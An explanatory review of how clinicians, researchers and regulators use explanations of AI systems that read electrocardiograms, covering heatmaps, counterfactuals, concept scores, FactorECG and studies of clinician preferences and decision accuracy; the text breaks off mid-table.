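# What clinicians, researchers and regulators need from explanations of medical AI

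## How AI reads an electrocardiogram and what counts as an explanation

An explanation of a medical AI system is an account of why it produced a particular output, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or an alert. Methods for producing these accounts are collectively called explainable AI, or XAI. Clinicians, researchers and regulators ask for explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that suits one group may be of little use to another.

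The electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity taken from the skin, is a good case for studying those differences. The test is cheap and very common, doctors have long read it by shared conventions, and AI systems now read it too. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) argue that the ECG is particularly suited to testing explanation methods because the signal repeats with every heartbeat and its parts have precise definitions.

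### The trace and how doctors read it

Each heartbeat starts with an electrical discharge that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. The muscle then recovers its charge. An ECG plots these changes as voltage against time. The discharge of the atria, the two small upper chambers, produces a low bump, the P wave. The discharge of the ventricles, the main pumping chambers, produces a tall, sharp spike, the QRS complex, whose highest point is the R wave. The line then normally runs flat for a moment (the ST segment) before rising into the T wave, which comes from the ventricles' recovery. The durations below come mainly from StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, and the heights from *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*.

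| Part of the trace | What it reflects | Normal duration | Rough height |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | Discharge of the atria | Up to 120 ms | 0.1–0.2 mV |
| PR interval | Time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex | 120–200 ms | – |
| QRS complex | Discharge of the ventricles | Under 120 ms, usually 60–100 ms | About 1 mV, with wide variation |
| ST segment | Pause between discharge and recovery | 80–120 ms | Level with the baseline |
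| T wave | Recovery of the ventricles | 120–160 ms | 0.1–0.3 mV |

These limits are conventions, and teaching sources differ on where to set them. The University of Utah's *Characteristics of the Normal ECG* puts the upper limit for the QRS complex at 100 ms, while *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues, 2025) reports the US cardiology societies' limit as 120 ms. The Utah guide also warns that its normal values are not absolute.

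A standard recording uses ten electrodes on the limbs and chest to produce twelve leads, which show the same electrical event from different angles. Six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) show the heart's activity in a vertical plane, and six chest leads (V1 to V6) show it in a horizontal one. The angles help doctors locate damage. For instance, a change in leads II, III and aVF points to the lower wall of the heart. However, Wagner and colleagues note that only two of the six limb leads are independent, and the other four are arithmetical combinations of them. This makes it hard to tell which limb lead a model relied on.

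*ECG-Image-Kit* (Shivashankara, Shervedani and colleagues, 2024) describes the conventions of printed electrocardiograms. On the page, 25 mm of width represents one second and 10 mm of height represents one millivolt. A small grid square, 1 mm across, therefore represents 40 ms by 0.1 mV, and a large square, 5 mm across, represents 0.2 seconds by 0.5 mV. Most printouts show 2.5 seconds of each lead, in three rows of four, with a continuous ten-second strip of one lead underneath for judging the rhythm. Most also carry a calibration mark, a rectangular pulse 1 mV high and 0.2 seconds wide. The University of Arkansas' *How to Interpret 12-Lead EKGs* tells students to check this mark before judging any height, because on the wrong scale a healthy heart can appear to have abnormally low voltages or a thickened ventricle.

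Doctors use these features to recognize atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. The atria fire so fast and chaotically that no distinct P waves appear, and only some of the impulses reach the ventricles. According to StatPearls, the hallmark is narrow QRS complexes at completely irregular intervals with no P waves between them. Anyone with some training can look for this pattern using a ruler.

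### Written rules and learned patterns

Computer interpretation of ECGs is much older than modern AI. *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway* traces it back to 1960 and cites a 1976 evaluation that put the programs' overall accuracy at 80% and concluded that an experienced physician should read every ECG after the computer. Conventional programs use rules written by people to find the waves, measure them and compare the measurements with fixed limits. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the example of a PR interval over 200 ms, which the machine reports as first-degree heart block, a delay between the atria and the ventricles. A doctor who doubts the report can take the same measurement from the printed ECG.

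Doctors still correct these programs often. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 automated reports produced at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles from 2011 to 2023 with the versions doctors finalised. The doctors had changed 31.3% of the reports, but any difference in wording counted as a change, so this figure is not an error rate. Where the program reported "anterior infarct", meaning damage to the front wall of the heart, they deleted the term 44.6% of the time. The finding they most often added was a prolonged QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave). The share of reports changed fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, as newer versions of the software came into use.

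Deep learning does not use written rules. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs a very large collection of labelled ECGs, sometimes millions, through the network and adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels. The input is the raw signal. A typical recording has twelve leads sampled 250 times per second for ten seconds, which gives 30,000 voltages. The network uses these to compute an output such as the probability of atrial fibrillation. It is not given a definition of a P wave. It may learn to depend on P waves, but no single parameter represents them, and a network has millions of parameters or more. Inspecting the parameters therefore does not explain the output, and XAI methods are meant to provide the missing explanation.

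### Tasks with and without a human rule

How far anyone can check an explanation depends on what the network is meant to detect. Cardiologists also perform some of these tasks. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* collects figures in which human experts caught about 71% of cases of atrial fibrillation or flutter (a related rhythm) and correctly cleared about 94% of the ECGs without either. The AI models in its comparisons did better on both measures. Even so, a doctor who disagrees with a network about atrial fibrillation can check the trace for P waves.

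The same holds for ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and for the heart attacks it causes. The agreed sign is a raised ST segment in at least two neighbouring leads. Namjouyan and colleagues give the threshold as 0.1 mV in most leads. In V2 and V3 it is 0.15 mV for women, 0.2 mV for men of 40 and over, and 0.25 mV for younger men. The sign is explicit but imperfect, since some blocked arteries never produce it.

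Other tasks have no such rule. One is estimating the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, which doctors normally measure with an ultrasound scan. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, date the start of the field to a 2019 study by Attia and colleagues, who trained a network on paired ECGs and scans from more than 44,000 patients to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less. The network reached an AUC of 0.93 on more than 52,000 other patients. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) Networks can also identify patients prone to atrial fibrillation from an ECG recorded while their rhythm is normal. These ECGs have P waves and regular beats, so they don't show the textbook sign of the condition.

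Doctors know that high potassium in the blood can produce peaked T waves and a wide QRS complex on an ECG, but these changes may be missing even when the level is dangerous. In a 2019 study, Galloway and colleagues trained a network on more than 1.5 million ECGs. It detected high potassium from leads I and II alone, with an AUC between 0.853 and 0.883 depending on the hospital.

For these tasks, a doctor can check the answer with a scan or a blood test but has no textbook to check the explanation against. If a heatmap for low ejection fraction highlights part of the QRS complex in lead V5, nobody can tell by looking whether that makes sense. Checking the answer can also mislead. Patients whom Attia's network flagged despite a preserved ejection fraction were more likely than others to develop a weak ventricle later, so some apparent false alarms may have been early detections.

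### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a neural network gives a patient's ECG a 95% probability of atrial fibrillation, and the doctor wants to know why. Current methods offer four different kinds of answer.

An attribution heatmap colours the trace according to how much each part counted towards the output. The simplest version, the saliency map, measures how much the output would change if the voltage at one point changed very slightly. The score for lead *l* at time *t* is the size of the derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*(*l*,*t*), where *f* is the network's output and *x* the recorded voltage. Other methods alter whole stretches of the signal and measure how the output changes. Two widely used techniques, SHAP and LIME, approximate the network around this one ECG with a simpler model and use it to estimate how much each part of the input contributed, as *UniCoMTE* (2025) explains. For the patient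 in question, a doctor would hope to see colour just before each QRS complex, where the P wave ought to be. Colour there would show only that this part of the trace mattered. As Wagner and colleagues point out, a heatmap doesn't show whether a high voltage, a low voltage or a particular shape was decisive, and different methods can colour different parts of the same trace.

A counterfactual explanation is a second ECG, as close as possible to the patient's own, that would have led the network to a different output. If the network detected atrial fibrillation, the second ECG might be the same trace with small P waves added and the beats evenly spaced. Overlaying the two traces shows where they differ and in what direction. Jang and Jo (2026) did the reverse in *ExECG*, a paper on an open-source toolkit for explaining ECG models. They began with an ECG that their network scored at 0.0005 for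 atrial fibrillation and generated a version that scored 0.7712. The altered trace had weaker P waves and irregular beats, as a cardiologist would expect, but it also had variations in height that atrial fibrillation does not directly explain.

The main difficulty with counterfactuals is keeping the altered ECG realistic. Jang and Jo used a generative model, a network that synthesises artificial ECGs. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) instead describes a method that retrieves a stored example, aligns its R waves with the patient's, and makes changes in as few places as possible. Counterfactuals produced by any technique describe only what would alter the network's output and do not predict what would alter the patient's heart.

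A concept score measures how strongly the output depends on a named clinical concept. The usual technique is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The researcher collects ECGs that show the concept, such as atrial fibrillation labelled by cardiologists, and ECGs that do not. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by the values they produce in one of the network's inner layers, which gives a direction in that layer that represents the concept. The score is the share of test ECGs for which a small step in that direction would raise the output. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence. In Jang and Jo's test, atrial fibrillation scored well above 0.5 in every layer they examined, while abnormal T waves and a slow heart rate scored close to 0.5. The result is expressed in terms doctors use, but it depends on the examples the researcher chose, and the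 method cannot detect concepts that nobody thought to test.

A written rationale is a short text from a language model, such as "irregular rhythm with no visible P waves, consistent with atrial fibrillation". It looks like a colleague's report. Sometimes the model that writes it has also read the trace. In other systems, a separate language model receives only the output of the network that read the trace, and perhaps some measurements, so it has no access to how that network reached its answer. In either case, almost any report of atrial fibrillation would mention the absence of P waves, so mentioning it is weak evidence that P waves influenced the output.

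### One patient or the whole model

The heatmap, the counterfactual and the rationale are local explanations because each concerns one output for one patient. A concept score is global because it summarises how the network behaves over many ECGs. Wagner and colleagues observe that local heatmaps may help a doctor but are not directly useful for an audit, which has to establish how a model behaves across groups of patients.

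They address this by combining local explanations into a broader one. They cut each recording into single beats, from 300 ms before the R wave to 500 ms after it, and averaged the heatmaps over the 100 ECGs that the network scored highest for each condition. Using the top 100 makes the pattern clear, but the average then describes the network's most confident cases, not the borderline ones. Aligning single beats suits the conditions they studied, such as old heart attacks, which change the shape of each beat, but it would discard the uneven spacing between beats that cardiologists look for in atrial fibrillation.

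All of these methods can be post hoc, meaning they are applied after training to a network that wasn't designed to be understood. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design. For atrial fibrillation, such a model might measure the variation between beats, test for P waves and combine the two results in a short formula, so that the calculation is itself the explanation. This works less well for ejection fraction, where nobody knows in advance which features to measure. *Addressing Explainability, Transparency and Interpretability Requirements of AI Models for ECG Analysis*, a review of 60 studies by Nguifo, Zago and colleagues, found post hoc methods in 80% of the models. Fewer than a quarter of the studies compared their model with a non-explainable one, so they provide little evidence on whether explainability reduces accuracy, or by how much.

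### Three groups, three decisions

A clinician has to decide whether to treat a particular patient, often under time pressure. If the AI flags atrial fibrillation, the clinician may prescribe a drug that prevents clots but can cause bleeding. If it flags low ejection fraction, the clinician usually orders a scan. Jang and Jo say that clinicians therefore prefer "ECG-native" explanations, which use the layout, units and vocabulary of an ordinary ECG report.

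A researcher must decide whether to trust a finding. When a network detects a weak ventricle from an ECG, it may have picked up a real trace of the disease or a quirk of the hospital that supplied the data. To tell these apart, other people must be able to rerun the same explanation method and compare the results, which is why Jang and Jo give reproducibility as the researcher's main requirement.

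A regulator deciding whether to allow a device onto the market must consider how it behaves across everyone it will be used on, rather than in an individual patient. Jang and Jo say that regulators expect consistent procedures that others can audit. Wagner and colleagues make a similar division based on how explanations are used, with categories for side-information for medical experts, auditing before deployment, and scientific discovery. Their study focuses mainly on the last two because, they argue, only user studies with cardiologists can show whether explanations help in patient care.

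Other people also have a stake in explanations. Patients may want to know why an AI system's output changed their care, hospitals have to choose which systems to buy and then monitor them, and developers use explanations to find faults before others do.

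## Why clinicians prefer explanations drawn on a familiar ECG

ECG-native output follows the layout, units and vocabulary of an ordinary ECG report, so both its form and its content are familiar to doctors. It uses the page layout they already know, with the usual lead order, millimetre grid and calibration mark. It also cites findings they would cite themselves, such as a PR interval of 230 ms or a raised ST segment in two neighbouring leads. An explanation can be familiar in form but not in content, or the reverse.

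| | Familiar content | Unfamiliar content |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar form** | A twelve-lead trace with the QT interval marked and its length in milliseconds | A twelve-lead trace with a heatmap over part of the QRS complex |
| **Unfamiliar form** | A bar chart ranking heart rate, PR interval and QRS duration by their influence | A list of values from one of the network's inner layers |

Jang and Jo complain that existing tools do not even draw their results on a standard twelve-lead grid with calibration marks. Their own toolkit prints one chart in that layout, with the patient's trace in blue, a counterfactual over it in green, and attribution scores as shading behind it. To keep the shading legible, they average the scores over 25 samples at a time in their example. At 250 samples per second, that is a tenth of a second, about the length of a whole QRS complex, so the shading can mark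 the complex but not a notch within it.

### Earlier interviews, without ECGs

Jang and Jo support their claim about clinicians' preferences with earlier interview studies. Two of these are often cited, and neither involved an ECG display.

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want* (2019), six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive care staff to imagine a warning that a patient might have a cardiac arrest within minutes, and the emergency staff to imagine a high urgency score for a patient who looked well. The clinicians wanted to know which variables led to the alert, and they wanted those variables to match evidence-based practice, partly so that they could justify their decisions to colleagues and patients.

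The clinicians also thought a score for the model's certainty would be useful alongside its prediction, and intensive care staff wanted to see what change in the patient had led to the prediction. The researchers advised leaving out details that would not affect what a doctor did next. For example, highlighting a patient's age doesn't help if the next step is the same at every age. They also concluded that counterfactuals and comparisons with similar patients would overload an intensive care doctor who has very little time to act. The clinicians were all responding to imagined tools, and most already knew something about machine learning.

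In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 doctors and nurses at a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich, then held a focus group and 11 interviews with clinicians and developers. They worked with a prototype that estimated the risk that a patient with bleeding around the brain would later lose blood supply to part of the brain. Its screen showed Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, as bars for facts known at admission and as a heatmap for laboratory results that changed over time.

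One senior doctor accepted the bars but did not find the heatmap useful. This doctor wanted to know whether the result made clinical sense, for example what the team had done on the day the risk rose. Another was content when the model relied on standard severity scales but became suspicious when it gave weight to white blood cells, because the doctor knew of no such link. When a result fitted established knowledge, clinicians could trust it without understanding how the model reached it.

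Both studies are evidence that clinicians want explanations with familiar content. The evidence that they want a familiar form is much weaker, because neither study compared the same explanation drawn in two ways.

### What clinicians said about ECG displays

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 clinicians in the UK's National Health Service. Eight worked in emergency medicine, five in cardiology, five in anaesthesia and critical care, and three in general practice. The other two were junior doctors. The researchers first asked the clinicians how they read ECGs and what they thought of the interpretations that ECG machines already print. They then showed the clinicians ECGs coloured by the team's own algorithm, with cool colours for a normal QT interval and warm colours for a prolonged one.

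Most of the clinicians did not trust the existing machine readings, and several had learned early in their careers to ignore them. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine reported a heart attack that the doctor could not find on the trace.

The clinicians interviewed liked the coloured traces, which let them concentrate on the part that was important to the algorithm's output. A trainee in anaesthesia and critical care said that colouring a stretch of the trace made the system's conclusion more convincing, whatever it was. A consultant in the same specialty worried that colour in one place would draw attention away from another, and interviewees suggested a button or filter to switch the colour on. They disagreed about whether software should mark an abnormality, such as a raised ST segment, or name the disease. Some preferred marking because it leaves the doctor to interpret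 the abnormality using everything else known about the patient.

The Manchester display coloured an ordinary ECG trace, and the colours represented an interval that a doctor can measure with a ruler. A neural network's heatmap can look much the same, but its colours represent influence on the network's output, which nobody can measure on paper. People who approved of the Manchester colours therefore wouldn't necessarily approve of heatmaps. The interviewees may not have cared about the difference, though. The journal version of the study, *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, reports that they appreciated the visual aid, but that its basis in explainable rules seemed of secondary importance to them. The display was also the researchers' own design, and the interviewees could compare it only with the machines'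 existing printouts.

In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, Beck and John (2025) surveyed medical professionals on two designs. One was a heatmap that coloured a trace from green to red by importance. The other was a counterfactual display with three traces: the patient's own, a minimally altered version that the model would classify as normal, and an average trace for the arrhythmia it had detected. All five respondents preferred the heatmap, saying that it clearly showed which parts of the signal mattered. The sample was very small, and respondents may have preferred the heatmap simply because reading one trace takes less work than comparing three.

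The heatmaps from Beck and John's own network were less reliable than this preference might suggest. Two of the four methods they tried produced abrupt jumps in colour that could confuse a reader. The two smoother methods highlighted the spike from a pacemaker and the wide QRS complex of a left bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the left ventricle. For beats that start too early in the atria, the colours did not consistently fall where a doctor would look. Doctors recognise these beats largely by their timing, but the network received each beat in a separate 0.6-second window, which contains little information about the previous beat.

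In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, three cardiology experts also gave positive first comments on the readability of counterfactuals laid over the original trace. However, the method still altered 78% of the signal, so readers have a lot to compare. The paper cites a review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology, only 11% of which involved clinical experts in the evaluation.

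### Preferences with other medical data

Two larger comparisons used tables of patient data instead of ECGs. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Their prototype used seven blood values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen sharply. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction:

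- a SHAP bar chart showing how much each blood value had contributed
- a table of counterfactuals, with altered blood values and the risk the model would then have given
- a short rule, known as an anchor, naming two blood values and the thresholds that led to the prediction.

Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first. They liked that they could take it in at a glance, and ten said it agreed with their own clinical judgement. Some asked for normal ranges, as on a laboratory report.

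Familiarity did not always help. Six participants misread the counterfactual table as a series of measurements over time, probably because blood results are often laid out that way. An explanation that only repeats a textbook criterion is easy to accept but adds little. Ten participants complained that the anchor, whose content was very familiar, was too simple or told them what they already knew.

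Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, gave ten hospital doctors in Pavia, Italy, ten real COVID-19 cases each, with predictions of whether each patient needed to be admitted. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. The doctors rated a SHAP chart, a decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the variables affect one another's probabilities) for how easy each was to understand and how much it helped them decide.

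SHAP was the favourite overall, but preferences differed by specialty. Infectious disease doctors chose it in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the tree in 36%, and one of them said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. What counts as familiar therefore depends on a doctor's training. It also varies between individuals. Two doctors rated each case independently, and no pair reached even moderate agreement.

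Both studies presented SHAP as a chart, so participants may have preferred the chart to tables, rules and diagrams, rather than SHAP to other methods. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* cites other interviews in which clinicians liked scores of this kind for their immediacy but warned that adding up separate factors can misrepresent a complicated patient.

### FactorECG and redrawn heartbeats

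Heatmaps do not show which property of a waveform mattered, so *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) proposes generating "what-if" waveforms instead. In Jang and Jo's test on potassium, three of their six heatmap methods emphasised the T wave. The counterfactual for a higher potassium level had a more peaked T wave, a wider QRS complex and a longer PR interval, all of which doctors associate with high potassium. The heatmaps had not shown the longer PR interval.

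FactorECG, a system developed at the University Medical Center Utrecht, makes redrawing part of the model itself. The developers started with 1.1 million ECGs from about 251,000 patients and reduced each recording to one typical beat per lead. They then trained two linked networks, which together form a variational autoencoder. The encoder compresses the twelve-lead beat into 32 numbers, called factors. The decoder tries to redraw the beat from those numbers alone. Training requires no diagnoses and adjusts both networks to minimise

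loss = reconstruction error + β × *D*

The reconstruction error is the difference between the original beat and the redrawn one. *D* measures how far the factors depart from independent, bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, and β sets the weight given to *D*. A higher β encourages each factor to capture a separate feature of the beat, but usually makes the redrawn beat less exact. After training, 21 of the 32 factors carried useful information.

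To find out what a factor represented, the developers set all the factors to zero, which makes the decoder draw an average beat. They then varied one factor from −5 to 5, kept the others at zero and overlaid the resulting beats. Varying factor 8, for instance, moved the P wave and so changed the PR interval.

The last step is diagnosis. For each of 35 standard ECG findings, the developers fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results:

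log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*₃₂*z*₃₂

Here *p* is the probability of the finding, each *z* is one of the patient's factors and each *w* is the weight of a factor. A doctor can see which factors raised the probability and look at a drawing of how each one changes the beat.

FactorECG reached an average AUC of 0.94 on these findings, compared with 0.96 for a conventional network trained on the same kind of data. For low ejection fraction, FactorECG reached 0.90 and the conventional network 0.91. But for that task, the developers replaced the regression with a large collection of decision trees and used SHAP to estimate how much each factor counted, which reintroduced a post hoc explanation at the final step.

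The factors also only partly match the terms doctors use. One factor had a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate, but the best match for the PR interval was 0.62. Because FactorECG works from a typical beat, it misses the irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation. Its decoder redrew some rare patterns poorly, including the raised ST segments of a suspected heart attack. Jang and Jo add that the software released for explaining FactorECG is too closely tied to that model to be easily used with others.

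Choosing how many factors to keep is also difficult. In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) trained similar autoencoders with different limits on how much information the factors could carry. The most restricted version used 18 factors and failed to reproduce some QRS peaks and T-wave shapes. The least restricted used 51, or 80 after they added a second large dataset, and its drawings were much closer to the originals. A doctor might learn to recognise 18 drawings, but 80 would be far harder.

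### From familiar to safe

The argument for showing an AI's output on a familiar ECG is that doctors read a familiar display faster, so they check the output better, which makes patients safer. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

There is little evidence on how quickly clinicians read different explanations. Bergomi and colleagues timed two doctors as they thought aloud. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on the SHAP explanation and more than 30 on the decision tree. Participants in the study by Haas and colleagues also described the bar chart as quick to read. These findings concern charts of patient data, and neither study timed anyone reading an ECG.

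Doctors who read an explanation faster don't necessarily check the prediction better, because they may spend the time saved on the next patient. The doctors in Pavia agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although the researchers had chosen cases in which half the predictions were wrong. The doctors saw all three explanations before answering, and there was no comparison group without explanations, so the result can't be attributed to any one format. Still, Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the decision tree, which is slower to read, may encourage more critical thought.

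A doctor can check an explanation that uses familiar findings. If the software reports a prolonged QT interval, for example, the doctor can measure it again. Presenting an output in a familiar form may only make it more persuasive, without making it easier to check. The Manchester trainee who felt that colour added weight to a conclusion might have felt the same if the conclusion had been wrong.

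The claim that better checking makes care safer assumes that doctors can tell when the AI is wrong and that the explanation reflects what the model used. Interviews cannot establish either assumption, and only experiments can test the effect on decisions. The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians find heatmaps "somewhat helpful", mainly as reassurance, and rarely change a patient's management because of them.

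Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues report that most of the Manchester interviewees had no particular wish to know how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. Some compared the algorithm with their own reading of ECGs, which relies partly on instinct. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that some clinicians likewise described their own work as a black box.

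Time pressure strengthened this view. One emergency doctor in the Manchester study said, "I actually want to know less", because staff were already overwhelmed. Cardiologists interviewed for *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, about a tool for following up atrial fibrillation, also said they had little time to study ECGs in detail. They liked being able to pick out high-risk patients from a red mark on a list. A few of the Manchester clinicians did want explanations, either to learn an algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients that their doctors understood the machines.

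However, the majority's condition is hard to meet, because no developer can guarantee a correct answer for an individual patient. The same clinicians distrusted current machines because they had seen them make mistakes. They were describing what they would accept from a very accurate system, which doesn't mean they would accept any system now on sale.

The clinicians cared little about explanations but liked the coloured traces, apparently because they wanted to know where to look more than why the AI had reached its result. They could then read the coloured part of the trace in the usual way. This convenience is a good reason to draw explanations on a familiar ECG, but it doesn't show that doing so helps doctors oversee the AI.

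The clinicians in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* most wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the AI. A display could stay simple and still offer more detail when someone asks for it. The Manchester interviewees suggested something similar, a button that switches on the AI's markings. One of the German cardiologists proposed showing the bar chart by default and the counterfactuals after a click.

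### When the ECG looks normal

Familiar explanations are hardest to provide when a network detects disease in an ECG that doctors would call normal. For example, a network might flag a weak left ventricle even though the rhythm is regular and every interval is within its limits. The software can still use the familiar grid, but it has no accepted criterion to cite. Shaulian and colleagues consider interpretability particularly important for conditions that doctors do not traditionally diagnose from an ECG.

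A heatmap would look just as authoritative here as it does for atrial fibrillation. One doctor might think of a plausible reason for the shading but have no way to know whether it was right. Another might dismiss the warning because it matched nothing in the textbooks.

The Zurich clinicians tended to doubt the model when it relied on unfamiliar markers, although one recognised that such a marker could be a discovery if the model was right. Bienefeld and colleagues also describe an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that clinicians trusted only once symptoms had appeared. Its alerts had to be delayed until then, so much of the advantage of an early warning was lost. Requiring every ECG explanation to cite an accepted criterion could have a similar effect, because it would exclude findings that doctors cannot make themselves.

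FactorECG offers a partial solution. Its most important factors for low ejection fraction corresponded to inverted T waves, a faster heart rate, raised ST segments, a longer PR interval and bundle branch blocks. Doctors know all of these signs, though none alone establishes that the ventricle is weak. The raised ST segments suggested that the model was partly detecting patients with an acute shortage of blood to the heart, who are common in large hospitals but rare among the general public. A model that relied on this sign might therefore perform worse in a screening programme.

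But an ECG with several of these signs looks abnormal. When an ECG looks normal, the warning may come from many small differences, each within the normal range. The decoder could draw them all without showing anything a doctor would recognise as abnormal.

Patlatzoglou and colleagues measured how much information such combinations can hold. They estimated patients' ages from the same 51 factors with two kinds of model. A linear model, which lets a reader follow each factor's contribution separately, was wrong by an average of 10.1 years. A small neural network, which can combine the factors in more complicated ways, was wrong by an average of 8.5 years. For identifying a patient's sex, the AUC was 0.84 with the linear model and 0.90 with the network. The networks used relationships between factors that separate drawings do not show.

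The researchers could still show how a typical beat changes with age. They trained another network to connect age with the factors, and the beats it drew for older patients had longer PR intervals and smaller QRS complexes. This gives doctors a recognisable picture of a pattern they would not normally use to estimate age. However, it describes patients in general and doesn't explain why the model gave a particular patient their result.

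When a network flags a possible weak ventricle, the clinician's immediate decision is whether to order an ultrasound scan. Knowing how many flagged patients turn out to have the condition may help more with that decision than seeing which part of the trace the network used. A warning of future atrial fibrillation is harder to check, because the patient's rhythm may stay normal through weeks of monitoring even if the warning is correct.

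## Whether explanations improve decisions, or tested accuracy is enough

When an AI warns of a weak ventricle, an explanation is useful only if clinicians who see the explanation order scans for the right patients more often than clinicians who see only the warning. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that explanations are the right goal and would rather developers prove that the AI is accurate.

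### Liking, trust and better decisions

Studies often don't distinguish between whether clinicians like an explanation, whether they trust the AI more after seeing it, and whether they make better decisions. A questionnaire is enough to measure liking and trust. To measure decisions, researchers need cases with known answers, a comparison with the same advice given without an explanation, and some advice that is wrong.

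The wrong advice matters because a more persuasive AI makes doctors more likely to accept bad advice (over-reliance) as well as good advice. In the invented example below, doctors diagnose ECGs using an AI's advice, with and without an explanation.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors correct when the AI is right | 80% | 90% |
| Doctors correct when the AI is wrong | 50% | 30% |
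| Doctors correct overall, if the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100 | 74% | 78% |
| Doctors correct overall, if the AI is right in 60 cases out of 100 | 68% | 66% |

The same explanation helps with the better AI and does harm with the worse one. If *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, *g* the doctors' gain when it is right and *h* their loss when it is wrong, then

overall change = *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *h*

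The gain and the loss cancel when *a* = *h* / (*g* + *h*), which here is 20/30, or two-thirds. A study that used only correct advice would find a gain of ten points but not measure the loss. The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, although missing a heart attack is usually far worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test.

### Deliberately biased advice

The best-known experiment with wrong AI advice appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI advice and six came with it, three from a reasonably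 accurate model and three from models the team had deliberately biased.

Half the participants also saw a heatmap of the X-ray. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

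Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows, in percentage points.

| | Advice only | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With biased advice, participants who saw heatmaps did about 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps therefore failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, though the trial doesn't show that they made matters worse, as the explanation does in the invented table. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The participants were answering a survey rather than treating patients, and they saw only heatmaps as explanations.

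### Experiments with ECGs

In *Tell Me or Show Me?*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors benefit from being shown where to look, which many of the clinicians interviewed in Manchester had wanted. They asked 23 physicians at the University Hospital Würzburg, with an average of four years' experience, to diagnose nine ECGs. Three came without help, three with the relevant segments marked in colour and three with a written diagnosis. The researchers told the physicians that a very good but imperfect algorithm had produced the help, although the help was always correct. An eye tracker recorded where the physicians looked.

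| | ECG only | Marked segments | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of viewing time on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Feeling of autonomy, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Only the gain from the written diagnosis was statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute easily to chance. The markings drew physicians' eyes to the right places, but time spent looking at those places did not correlate with accuracy. Many participants found the markings distracting and hard to ignore, and 14 of the 23 preferred the written diagnosis. However, the written diagnosis gave physicians the answer, while the markings only showed them where to look, so the experiment did not test what an explanation adds to advice.

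OwnYourAI's *AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, a consultancy's summary of a larger experiment by the same group, reports that 58 physicians diagnosed ECGs with no help, with a written diagnosis, or with both a written diagnosis and markings. The help appeared either from the start or after the physician had studied the ECG alone.

| | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
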